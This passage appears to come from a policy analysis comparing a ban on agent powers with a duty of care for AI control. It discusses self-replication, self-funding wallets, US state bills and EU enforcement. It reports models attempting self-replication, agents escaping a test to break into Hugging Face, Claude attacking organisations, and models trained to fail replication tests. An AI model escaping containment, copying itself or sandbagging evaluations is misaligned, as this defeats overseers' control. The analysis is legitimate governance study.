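A ban on the ability to replicate also covers many agents that would never try it. AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts in its tests, according to Air and colleagues, even though models' success rate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. But they also cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2025) in which more than half of the models tried to replicate under operational pressure when they had access to a computer cluster. As the ability becomes more common, Clause A will probably forbid more harmless agents unless developers restrict what their agents can reach.

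### Agents with wallets

The evidence on self-funding is thinner. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) argues that agents with cryptocurrency are harder to control than agents with bank accounts. A bank must identify its customers, and it can freeze an account or halt a payment. Anyone can open a cryptocurrency account without identification, and no central authority can reverse a transaction. However, the companies that issue the main stablecoins, tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar, can freeze those tokens, so the paper's claim that cryptocurrency accounts can never be frozen is too broad. This exception matters because Automatons pay for their computing in stablecoins.

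A well-known example is an AI agent called Terminal of Truths. It had a wallet containing a token named after a meme, and promoted the token until its holding was worth more than $1 million. An agent with that much money could pay for a lot of computing, so Clause A might well forbid it. But the example doesn't show an agent using money to stay online after its operators tried to stop it.

Many supposed financial agents do not even control their own money. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026), a survey of agents that people use for cryptocurrency investment, concludes that the vast majority do not trade autonomously. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a review from a research group called IC3, warn of "unstoppable autonomous agents". But they also think that AI and cryptocurrency are at a very early stage of integration, and that researchers still have to find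 out which threats are realistic. (Juels edited this review as well as co-writing the 2025 paper, so the two warnings are not independent.)

Denton, who works on payments at the Bank of England, suggests limits on agents' money instead of a ban. Writing in a personal capacity on the staff blog Bank Underground, he says governments could cap how much an agent may hold or spend, restrict what it may buy, and require people to register any wallet it controls. Authorities could also prepare to cut off an agent's access to payments in an emergency. He concedes that cryptocurrency could weaken these controls, but expects that agents will still need to exchange it for ordinary money and that exchanges and stablecoin issuers could enforce the rules.

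Unlike Clause A, a cap can distinguish between degrees of danger. Suppose the limit is $200 a month. Air and colleagues put the cost of renting hardware for Qwen3.6-27B at $1 to $2 an hour, or $720 to $1,440 for a 30-day month. An agent that ran its own copy of the model continuously would reach the limit in four to eight days. An automaton that rented a cheap server and bought small amounts of time on another company's model could stay under the limit, but that company could cut it off. So the cap would mostly stop the agents that are hardest to shut down, but it would need regular revision as computing gets cheaper.

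### When judges make mistakes

Clause B looks better than Clause A in most of these cases, but only if courts apply it well. To see how much this matters, suppose that companies have deployed 1,000 agents, 10 of them dangerous, and that a list of forbidden powers flags 60 agents, including 6 of the dangerous ones. The list would stop 54 harmless agents and miss 4 dangerous ones.

Now suppose a judge examines all 1,000 agents under a standard, recognising 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly condemning 5% of the rest. The judge catches 9 of the 10 dangerous agents, but 5% of the 990 harmless agents is about 50, so the standard stops almost as many harmless agents as the list does. If the judge wrongly condemned 6% of them, the standard would stop about 59 and be more over-inclusive than the list.

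Standards are therefore over-inclusive too, although this is harder to see. Anyone reading Clause A can see that it forbids harmless cloud workers. Judges applying Clause B will wrongly condemn some companies, perhaps because an agent's mistake looks more predictable in hindsight than it was, but readers can't tell from the clause which companies those will be.

The choice then depends on how much worse it is to miss a dangerous agent than to stop a harmless one. If the two are equally bad, the list does only slightly worse, with 58 mistakes to the judge's 51 or so. If a miss is 100 times worse, the list's mistakes do 454 units of harm and the judge's about 150. The judge could then wrongly condemn more than a third of the harmless agents before the list became the better choice. Supporters of a ban often stress that losing control could be irreversible. In this example, that favours the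 standard, because the list misses more of the dangerous agents. It would favour the list if the judge caught fewer than 6 dangerous agents, or caught them too late.

A legislature could also use the list as a first filter and let a judge review only the agents that it flags, much as a rebuttable presumption would:

| | List alone | Judge alone | List, then judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous agents stopped, out of 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 or 6 |
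| Harmless agents stopped, out of 990 | 54 | About 50 | About 3 |

The filter removes nearly all the over-inclusion, assuming the judge is as accurate about flagged agents as about others. But it misses at least the 4 dangerous agents that the list misses. If the legislature adds a general duty to catch those, and the judge also reviews the other 940 agents, the totals go back to 9 and about 50. Combining a ban with a duty therefore means accepting either some missed dangers or some wrongful findings, unless the judge becomes more accurate.

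The example also favors the standard by assuming that a judge examines every agent. If the judge could examine only 100, chosen at random, they would catch about one dangerous agent and wrongly condemn about five harmless ones.

### Counting real incidents

Real figures could replace some of the invented ones, most usefully the share of loss-of-control incidents in which an agent used a listed power and the share of harmless deployments that have one. In the example, 60% of dangerous agents and about 5.5% of harmless ones have a listed power, a ratio of roughly 11. The powers would be a good warning sign if the real ratio were close to that, but if it were close to one, banning them would be little better than choosing agents at random.

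Researchers could start with METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which catalogues 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions, and scores each for how far the agent exceeded its task and how much it deceived people. They could also record whether each agent copied itself, changed itself or paid for its own operation, and whether it was able to. If most of the serious cases resembled the one at Hugging Face, the argument for Clause A's particular list would be much weaker.

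The count would include only incidents that somebody noticed, and an agent that copied itself and got away is among the least likely to appear in it. As Uuk and colleagues point out, people may be unable to detect the most severe losses of control, or to recover from them. A power that was rare in small incidents could also be essential to a very large one. Supporters of a ban could therefore reasonably keep their view even if the count did not support it, but they would be relying on a theory about future systems rather than on the record of present ones.

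Better investigations would help with the cases that do come to light. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. SB 53 already requires large developers in California to report critical safety incidents. The state could add three questions to the reporting form, one for each power.

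## What developers can know in advance

A law that closely matches the danger can still work badly if developers cannot tell what it requires until a court has ruled. Before releasing an agent, a company has to decide how long to test it, which passwords to give it and how many people should watch it. If the law is clear, the company can work out what these precautions will cost, and its investors and insurers can check that it has taken them. If the law is unclear, one company may drop a harmless product while another releases one that may break the law. It also seems unfair to punish someone for violating a requirement that no legislature or court had yet spelled out.

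Under Kaplow's definition, lawmakers settle a rule's content before anyone acts, which makes it easier for developers to know in advance what a rule requires. But a rule's wording can still be unclear. Clause A applies to an agent that "can" start "a copy of itself", and both expressions have several plausible meanings. Standards are also clearer in some cases than in others. A driver in Montana could not know whether 85 mph was "prudent" on an empty road, but could be fairly confident that 40 was and 140 was not.

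### Too much care or too little

Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, showed that a vague law can make companies either too cautious or too willing to take chances, even if they care only about their average profit.

Suppose a developer can spend 0, 10, 20 or 30 on keeping an agent under control. A clear rule requires 20, so the developer knows it will be liable if it spends less and not liable otherwise. Under a vague standard, more care only lowers the chance of liability. The table adds the cost of care to the penalty the developer can expect on average. All the numbers are invented.

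| Spending on care | Chance of liability under the standard | Total cost if the penalty is 100 | Total cost if the penalty is 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90 | 22.5 |
| 10 | 60% | 70 | 25 |
| 20 | 30% | 50 | 27.5 |
| 30 | 5% | 35 | 31.25 |

Under the standard, the developer spends 30 when the penalty is 100, which is more than the rule would require. When the penalty is 25, it spends nothing and accepts a 90% chance of liability. Under the rule, it spends 20 in both cases, because 20 is less than either penalty.

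Any penalty above 20 produces the required care under the rule, but only a penalty between about 33 and 40 does so under the standard. The rule therefore leaves the legislature much more room for error in setting the penalty. But the legislature must also be right that 20 is the correct level of care. If a particular agent needs 30 worth of care, the rule gives its developer no reason to provide the last 10.

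Calfee and Craswell's own model is more general. It describes a company's conduct by a single number, x, the amount of risk the company takes. Taking more risk brings the company a benefit, B(x), and imposes an expected harm on others, L(x). F(x) is the chance that a court will find that much risk unlawful and make the company pay for all of the harm. The company's expected profit is then:

> B(x) − F(x)L(x)

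Call the level of risk that is best for society as a whole x\*. For a company at that level, taking slightly more risk changes its expected profit at this rate (L′ and F′ are the rates at which L and F rise):

> [1 − F(x\*)]L′(x\*) − F′(x\*)L(x\*)

The first part is positive because the company might escape liability, so it ignores some of the extra harm. The second part has the opposite effect because extra risk makes the company more likely to have to pay for everything, including harm that lawful conduct would also have caused. The company takes too little care if the first part is larger and too much if the second is larger.

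A legislature can alter this balance without changing the wording of the duty. If liable companies pay only for the harm beyond what lawful conduct would have caused, the second part disappears and uncertainty always leads to too little care. A heavy penalty for barely crossing the line pushes companies toward too much care. But someone has to estimate how courts will behave to choose the right penalty.

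It is hard to say whether developers of AI agents would take too much care or too little. Calfee and Craswell find that too little care is most likely when the ideal is to reduce the risk almost to zero, because the expected harm is then small and a company gains little by lowering its chance of paying for it. Most people would want the risk of an agent escaping to be about that low. But a catastrophe could be so harmful that even a tiny chance of one makes the expected harm large. A company cannot pay out more than it owns, however, which weakens its incentive to take care. Companies that dislike risk will take more care than Calfee and Craswell's model predicts.

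The model also applies to rules. Calfee and Craswell point out that random errors in how courts measure a company's conduct have much the same effect as uncertainty about where the legal limit is. If developers cannot predict whether a court will find that an agent "can" copy itself, Clause A will distort their spending just as a vague duty would.

### California's attempt at a duty of care

California came close to enacting a standard much like Clause B. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied mainly to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing. It would have required developers to take "reasonable care" to implement safeguards against critical harms, such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. One kind of critical harm involved a model acting with limited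 human oversight in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill would also have banned releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm.

Courts deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have looked at four things:

- the quality of its written safety protocol
- how faithfully it followed the protocol
- how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models
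- how rigorously it investigated and managed the risks.

The bill called these factors "relevant but not conclusive". It required developers to publish their protocols, with some redactions, so a company could have compared its own with its rivals' before releasing anything. But even the best protocol in the industry would not have guaranteed the company protection from a lawsuit.

The R Street Institute's *Coalition letter on California bill SB 1047* said an early draft set an "unreasonable and impractical standard" because developers would have had to guarantee that nobody could misuse their models. By June 2024, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), the bill instead required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that they would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk. Critics still thought the language was too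 vague, and Fortune (2024) reported that they expected developers to fear liability for what customers did with a model.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made this argument in a letter to Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill. The bill specified only that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty", which left open how much less than certainty would be enough. The firm conceded that lawsuits could eventually clarify the term, but it expected uncertainty to hold developers back in the meantime, when AI development would matter most.

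Two weeks later Wiener replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" and added the four factors. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the bill's sponsors, explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that reasonable care is the most common standard in existing liability law. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) says the change probably made the bill less rigorous but more predictable, since courts have applied "reasonable care" for hundreds of years. Most of those precedents are about things like cars and surgery, so developers would have learned more from them about how a court would analyze a case than about what it would decide for an AI model.

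Supporters also argued that developers already had a duty of care. Wiener (2024) pointed out in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that anyone harmed by a model can sue under ordinary tort law, whereas only the attorney general could have sued under the bill. The sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* claims that the bill would have given developers more clarity than tort law does. The developer Anthropic declined to support the bill in July 2024, but in August Anthropic (2024) listed clarifying the standard of care among the bill's benefits.

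This is a good reply to anyone who compares the bill with having no law at all, because a developer without a statute still faces a vaguer standard under tort law. It is a weaker reply to someone who wants a clear rule, because the bill would have added to tort law without replacing it.

### Why the duties disappeared

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which instead requires large developers to publish safety plans and follow them. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) did not mention reasonable care or object to vagueness, so the message does not support reading this change as a rejection of vague duties.

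Newsom objected mainly to the threshold of cost and computing power, which was one of the clearest rules in the bill. He thought it was under-inclusive, because it would miss small models that might prove just as dangerous, and over-inclusive, because it would impose strict requirements on "even the most basic functions" of large ones. Yet SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and drops the duty that he did not criticise, so the veto message probably does not explain the change. SB 53 also imposes much lighter duties on developers, which may have mattered more.

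New York similarly changed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 banned large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Lawyers writing on JD Supra noted that regulators or courts would have to work out what "unreasonable risk" meant. Governor Kathy Hochul approved the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it to resemble California's law more closely, according to the law firm Davis Polk. She signed the amendments in March 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, as the law firm Wiley reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

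Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the amended law no longer contains the ban. It also no longer requires developers to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the report. Developers could easily tell whether they had hired an auditor, so legislators could have kept this requirement if they had only wanted to remove vague ones.

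Andreessen Horowitz's letter shows the same pattern. Vagueness was one of its seven main objections, but it also opposed the bill's numerical threshold, which it called arbitrary, and the requirement to be able to shut a model down. Both provisions are much clearer than "reasonable assurance". The firm may have sincerely disliked vagueness, but it would probably have opposed an equally strict bill with clear wording.

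There is some theoretical reason to think that companies value clarity for its own sake. Baker and Raskolnikov's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* considers regulators who concentrate on the worst offenders. Many do so because egregious violations "are easier to prove in court", according to the pair's summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017). Under such regulators, a company gets no reward for complying by a wide margin, but it pays more for falling far short than for just missing. Greater uncertainty makes both extremes more likely, so on balance it costs the company money. This is why large companies sometimes accept stricter rules in exchange for clarity.

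In this model, uncertainty can cost a company a lot while barely changing how much care it takes. Companies therefore have good reason to complain about vague laws even when the vagueness doesn't harm the public. Muchmore (2016), in *Uncertainty, Complexity, and Regulatory Design*, warns that arguments for legal certainty are often really arguments about who should gain or lose.

In the United States, open-ended duties for AI developers have been hard to enact and easy to bargain away. Whether they fail in practice is unknown, because neither state ever enforced one. Legislators still use standards. SB 53, in the codified text that Counsel Stack publishes, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk". The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026), a July 2026 bill, includes a definition that depends on whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic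 risk.

### Bans with unclear words

The clauses that California and New York abandoned included bans on releasing models with an "unreasonable risk", so a ban can be as vague as any duty. Some attempts to name dangerous powers or traits are just as vague.

In June 2026 Representative Brad Sherman of California proposed widening a definition in a House bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Sherman, 2026) would add any AI process that "may possess" certain features. These include "one or more indicator properties of ambition", including those of misalignment, recursive self-improvement, hacking, or deception to achieve "uncontrollable goals". Other features include indicator properties of self-awareness and of "instrumental goal presentation", perhaps a typo for "preservation".

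A developer applying this would have to decide what ambition is in a computer program, which properties indicate it, and how likely it must be before the program "may" have it. The examples don't help much. A bank might use an AI tool to break into its own network and find weaknesses. The tool hacks, so it arguably has an indicator property of ambition, even though it does exactly what the bank wants.

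The amendment bans nothing by itself, and the harm from its wording would depend on how the larger bill used the term. A companion amendment from Sherman uses "ambition" harmlessly, because no one can be fined for misunderstanding it. It expresses the sense of Congress that the government and AI companies should research how to control systems' ability to develop self-awareness, ambition or self-replication.

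The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill in the U.S. Congress from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, also has very broad definitions. Its "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which an AI system behaves contrary to its instructions, deviates from its operators' rules, or operates beyond the scope they intended. Read literally, this covers a chatbot that writes 120 words when its operator set a limit of 100. The bill defines "scheming behavior" as deceiving designers or operators, for instance by hiding capabilities, but does not specify how to tell deception from an ordinary mistake.

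No penalty depends on these definitions, so their breadth would cause developers little difficulty in knowing whether they have complied. The bill would require developers of models above 10^26 operations to take part in a federal testing programme and hand over information on request. A company that refuses, or deploys a model without complying, would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. A developer can know that it has enrolled without knowing what counts as scheming. The definitions would guide what the programme studies, so it is reasonable for them to be broad.

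The bill defines superintelligence partly as AI that has certain traits or "can easily be modified to exhibit" them. Sanders and Casar use the same phrase to describe what their bill would ban, with a maximum sentence of 20 years, so the wording could do more harm there. It is unclear who must be able to make the modification or how much they may spend on it, and a change that is easy for a leading AI company could be impossible for everyone else.

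### Prison and fair notice

American courts can refuse to enforce a law that is too vague, because the Constitution bars the government from taking a person's life, liberty or property without due process. A criminal law is void for vagueness if it doesn't give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids, or if it gives officials so little guidance that it invites arbitrary enforcement. Andreessen Horowitz's letter quotes the Supreme Court on both points. In 2012 the Court wrote that laws "must give fair notice of conduct that is forbidden or required". In 2019 it warned that vague laws let "relatively unaccountable police, prosecutors, and judges" define crimes.

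In *Johnson v. United States*, a 2015 case about violent felonies, the government argued that some crimes clearly posed a serious risk of injury. The Court replied that a vague law is not constitutional merely because some conduct plainly falls within it. The sponsors of a superintelligence ban therefore could not defend it against a vagueness challenge just by describing a machine that everyone would call superintelligent.

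A law can use a standard without being unconstitutionally vague. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), the Supreme Court rejected a vagueness challenge to the criminal part of federal antitrust law, which depends on whether a restraint of trade is unreasonable. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that people's fate often depends on correctly estimating a matter of degree. Courts also tolerate more vagueness in laws that carry civil rather than criminal penalties. *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982) adds that businesses can be expected to study the laws that affect them, and that a law is easier to defend against a vagueness challenge if it punishes only people who knew what they were doing.

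Clause B, with a civil penalty, would therefore probably survive a challenge. A criminal ban on deploying agents that copy themselves probably would too, if the drafter chose one meaning of "copy". The Sanders-Casar bill is more vulnerable to one because it bans traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. Judges in *Johnson* struggled to imagine an ordinary burglary, and jurors applying this bill would have to decide what a model might one day become or contribute to, a question on which experts disagree.

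In the bill's defence, some of its six traits, such as hacking, are fairly definite. The bill also apparently requires at least recklessness for a prison term, which protects executives who had no warning. That requirement is less helpful to an executive who knew everything about the model and still could not tell whether, say, it would "greatly accelerate" AI research. A court might also interpret such wording narrowly rather than strike it down.

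A drafter can avoid most of the problem by tying the prison sentence to a test. The law could forbid releasing a model that installs a working copy of itself on a second computer in more than, say, 5% of trials of a published test. Developers could run the test themselves before release. But the ban would then cover only what the test measured, and a developer could train a model to fail at copying itself during the test.

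### Guidance and advance rulings

Supporters of a duty can answer much of this by pointing out that the companies building the most advanced agents have lawyers and can ask the regulator what it wants. American taxpayers can already ask the Internal Revenue Service for a private letter ruling, which explains how the law applies to a planned transaction. A developer could likewise describe an agent's permissions, monitoring and shutdown system, and an agency could promise not to penalise the developer as long as the description was accurate. In Calfee and Craswell's terms, the ruling would almost eliminate the chance of liability for that design.

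SB 1047 offered something weaker, since developers had to consider guidance from several official bodies but following it did not guarantee compliance. The June 2024 version would also have had a new state division propose model jury instructions, from which developers might have learned a good deal about how courts would judge them. The August amendments removed the division. Calvin lists the three main tasks that moved to an existing agency, and the jury instructions are not among them. Legislators were responding to complaints about bureaucracy, but they may have made the law harder to predict.

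Nonbinding guidance also tends to become compulsory in practice. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that courts often use official guidelines to decide what is reasonable, so a developer that departs from them takes a risk. Rulings would have to be quick. If a company changes its agent every month and the agency takes six months to reply, each ruling will cover an outdated version.

Small developers benefit much less from this arrangement, because legal advice costs about the same whether a product is large or small. In the earlier example, suppose a ruling costs 10 and confirms that spending 20 on care is enough. With a penalty of 100, the ruling is worth buying, because the developer pays 30 in total, compared with 35 if it faces the vague standard without help.

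Now suppose a small developer faces the same choices at a tenth of the scale, with care costing 0, 1, 2 or 3 and a penalty of 10. Its best choice without a ruling costs 3.5 on average, while getting a ruling would bring its total cost to 12, so it will not ask for one. If its product is worth only 3, it will drop the product. It would have gone ahead under a clear rule that required care costing 2.

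Andreessen Horowitz made a similar argument, contrasting large companies' "armies of lawyers" with startups that rely on expensive outside counsel. Wiener answered that the bill did not apply to startups because it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The firm replied that a startup could still fall under the bill by adapting someone else's model. The August amendments mostly fixed this by exempting anyone who spent less than $10 million on the adaptation.

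Clause B has no such threshold, and a bakery with an ordering agent is unlikely to buy a ruling. The drafter could exempt small deployers or give them a safe harbour. An agency could also publish its rulings with the trade secrets removed, as the Internal Revenue Service does. A small developer with a similar enough agent could then rely on the reasoning, but not on the agency's promise to the original applicant.

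### Measuring clarity

An experiment could settle much of this disagreement. Researchers could write fifty descriptions of AI agents, from ordinary cloud services and shopping assistants to alarming cases, and ask lawyers, engineers and retired judges whether each agent breached Clause A and whether it breached Clause B. If nine in ten respondents agreed on the typical case under Clause A and only six in ten under Clause B, the argument from clarity would be sound. If agreement was about equal, a legislature could choose between the clauses on other grounds. Researchers could then repeat the exercise with a page of official guidance added to Clause B to see how much the guidance narrows the gap.

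Researchers could not tell from low agreement alone whether developers would take too much care or too little. They would also need to know what precautions cost and what developers expect to pay if they lose in court. Existing penalties are a rough guide to the second. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company subject to its main duty. If a legislature backed a vague duty of control with a penalty that small, developers would be more likely to take too little care than too much.

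## Detecting and proving a breach

The earlier calculations assumed that a developer who breaks a clear rule always pays the penalty. In practice, the authorities have to notice the breach, trace it to a person or company, and prove it. Suppose they notice half of all breaches, trace 80% of those, and prove half of the cases they trace. Only 20% of breaches lead to a penalty (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5), so a penalty of 100 costs the developer 20 on average. Complying with the clear rule also costs 20, so the developer would have no financial reason to comply. The fourth step, stopping the agent, doesn't affect this calculation, but it does affect how much damage the agent does.

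### Noticing

An agent that can copy itself but has never done so looks the same from outside as one that can't. If it does start a copy, the cloud company sees only a customer renting another machine, which is routine. Self-funding is easier to trace because payments leave records, though a cryptocurrency ledger shows only which wallet paid, not who controls it.

Carelessness is just as hard to detect. A company that ignores its security alerts may show no outward sign until an agent escapes, and even then the victim may find out first. Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in three days before OpenAI's own alert prompted an investigation.

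Both clauses therefore depend heavily on people inside the companies. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for businesses that build on other companies' models. Clause A makes a whistleblower's job easier, because an employee can report that an agent starts copies without approval and an inspector can check. Under Clause B the same employee has to report that the company isn't careful enough, which managers can dismiss as a difference of opinion.

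Breaches may also be getting harder to detect. The European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically more difficult to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

### Tracing

OpenAI came forward within days of Hugging Face's disclosure. Someone running an open-weight model on a rented server might never have come forward, and neither clause would have helped the police find that person. Requiring cloud companies to know who their customers are would help more, under either clause.

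After investigators identify the agent, they must decide who is responsible for it. Clause A focuses on the deployer, which limits the number of suspects, but it fails if the deployer is an untraceable individual or, as with Automaton, another agent. Clause B also covers the developer, who is usually easier to find, but the two can blame each other. The developer can say the deployer gave the agent too many passwords, and the deployer can say the model ignored its instructions.

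Existing laws raise a similar problem. A legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the Hugging Face breach violated California's computer crime law, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. That law mostly concerns people who *knowingly* access a computer without permission, and it is not obvious that a company acts knowingly when it hasn't noticed what its agents are doing. Both model clauses avoid this difficulty because neither requires knowledge for civil liability.

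### Proving

Under Clause A, the government must prove that somebody deployed an agent, that the agent had one of the three powers, and that it could use that power without human approval. Tests are good evidence of the second point. They favour the government, because one success shows that an agent can copy itself, while any number of failures leaves some doubt. But rare behaviour takes many trials to find. If an agent copies itself in 1% of runs, 100 independent trials have only a 63% chance of catching it, and it takes about 300 to reach 95%.

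The test must also reproduce the conditions at the time of the alleged breach, including the agent's passwords and network access, which the company may have changed since. If the prosecutor can't reconstruct those conditions, the test doesn't prove what the agent could do then. If the law forbids only the use of a power, logs can settle whether a breach occurred without any test, but the company usually holds them.

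Anyone bringing a case under Clause B must prove what care the company owed and that it fell short. A victim who sues for compensation must also show that the failure caused the harm. Proving that the company fell short can be easy. OpenAI itself reported that it did not run its monitoring software on the tests that went wrong. Proving what care it owed is harder, because only a handful of companies build frontier models. If none of them had monitored such tests, OpenAI could argue that it met the standard of its industry. Courts don't have to accept this argument, since a whole industry can be careless, but they would need an expert to explain what OpenAI should have done instead, and most such experts work for the defendant or its competitors.

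A breach of Clause A is therefore easier to prove when inspectors can access the agent in its original setting. Clause B has an advantage when they can't, because meeting notes, staffing records and unread alerts survive after a company has changed or deleted the agent. Either way, a company's own records can be the best evidence against it, so it has a reason to keep fewer of them unless the law requires them.

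### Stopping

A judge enforcing Clause A can order the company to withdraw the agent or remove the power. Enforcing Clause B takes more work because American federal courts must describe in reasonable detail what an injunction requires, so a judge cannot just tell a company to be more careful. The judge has to specify a spending cap, a monitoring system or a working off switch, and so writes a rule for that one company.

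Either order arrives late if the authorities learn of the problem from the news, when copies may already be beyond reach.

### When payment comes too late

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by the economist Steven Shavell, compares two ways of making dangerous activities safer. Under liability, a company is careful because it must pay for the harm it causes. Under safety regulation, the government sets requirements and enforces them before anyone is hurt. Shavell thinks the choice depends on four things: whether companies or regulators know more about the risk, whether a company could pay for all the harm it might do, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

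Two factors usually favour liability over regulation: companies tend to know their own products best, and courts have nothing to do unless something goes wrong. Regulation is the better choice when harms are very large or hard to trace.

Suppose an AI company is worth $50 billion and its agents have a 2% chance each year of causing $500 billion of damage. A precaution that halved that chance would save the public $5 billion a year on average, but it would save the company only $500 million, because the company can't lose more than it has. If the precaution costs $1 billion, a rational company will do without it. Insurance helps only up to the amount insured. If the disaster were so bad that no court could collect anything, the threat of liability would not deter the company. Prison terms would help somewhat, since an executive of a bankrupt company can still go to jail, but they too require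 a functioning court and a culprit.

Shavell's argument supports early enforcement. It doesn't support bans over duties, because a regulator could also inspect a company's precautions under Clause B before launch. Clause A is somewhat easier to enforce early, because an inspector can test for a power that an agent has never used. Shavell recommended combining liability and regulation, since regulators miss things and companies can't always pay for the harm they cause.

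### Testing inside the laboratory

A ban on a capability has to begin with tests, because a capability exists before anybody uses it. Testing just before public release is too late for some dangers. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) points out that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally six months before releasing it. Companies may also keep some models in-house permanently. To extend Clause A to internal use, a drafter would have to replace "deploy" with "run" or "use" and exempt approved tests, so that researchers could still find out what their models can do.

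Such tests are risky because checking whether an agent will break out of a sandbox means giving it the chance to do so. The July agents escaped during a test of their hacking skills. A law that requires testing therefore also needs requirements for how to test, such as isolated machines and live monitoring. These requirements would mostly be rules, even in a law that otherwise relied on a duty.

### When outcomes are hard to measure

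Governments have used outcome duties for decades in other fields. In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer argue that these duties suit cases where the government can measure the outcome. If it can't, and companies differ too much for one set of instructions to fit them all, they suggest requiring companies to plan for the risk and follow their plans. SB 53 takes this approach. In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017), Coglianese warns that the case for outcome duties remains largely theoretical, because researchers have produced little evidence on how they work in practice.

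New Zealand's Building Act of 1991 replaced detailed construction requirements with a code that stated the results buildings had to achieve. Walls and roofs, for example, had to keep out water that could cause "undue dampness" or damage. Builders could follow an official method or persuade the local council or a private certifier that another method would work as well. Many built houses with flat sealed cladding and little or no roof overhang. Water got behind the cladding, couldn't get out, and rotted the timber frames.

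In 2009 the accountancy firm PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated for the government that about 42,000 homes were affected and that the total cost would be NZ$11.3 billion. Its range for the number of homes was 22,000 to 89,000, so more than fifteen years after the reform nobody knew, even to within a factor of four, how many homes had failed to meet the code.

All four steps of enforcement went badly. The damage was hidden inside walls and often took years to show. Owners then had to work out whether the designer, the builder, the cladding manufacturer or the certifier was to blame. Many building companies had dissolved by then, an example of Shavell's problem of companies that cannot pay, so councils that had approved the work paid much of the compensation. A ten-year time limit barred some owners from suing, and a court order could not reverse the rot.

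Peter May (2003), in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes*, blames a lack of accountability. The reform gave builders more freedom without making sure that anyone competent checked their work. The government responded with a new Building Act in 2004, builder licensing, and much more detailed official guidance on keeping water out, but it kept the performance-based code.

The case is weaker evidence against outcome duties than it first appears. Part of the trouble came from a specific technical standard, which began to allow untreated timber in wall frames in the 1990s. British Columbia also had thousands of leaking apartments in the same period, under a more prescriptive code. But AI agents raise the same danger of relying on an outcome that inspectors can't observe when they give approval. A builder could at least have tested a sample wall by spraying it with a hose, whereas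 there is no accepted test of whether an agent will stay under control for a year.

### Europe's first cases

The European Union is now trying to enforce something close to an outcome duty against AI developers. The Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, and sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers that escalate:

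- The Commission can demand documents.
- It can evaluate a model. The European Commission's text of *Article 92* lets it appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including source code.
- It can request measures under *Article 93*, up to withdrawing or recalling a model.

These powers address the problem that companies hold most of the evidence. The Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But Article 101 allows a fine only if the company broke the law "intentionally or negligently", so the Commission must show intent or negligence even when the Act's requirement is precise.

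The first serious cases concern the Hugging Face break-in and a separate incident in which Anthropic's Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies volunteered documents. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. It asked, among other things, whether the companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape. Uuk adds that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since.

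On December 4 Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Nearly five months after the break-in, the Commission was still at the first of its three powers. That is very slow compared with the agents, which needed days, but not slow for the Commission. Christoph notes that its early cases against social media platforms produced no fines in their first year.

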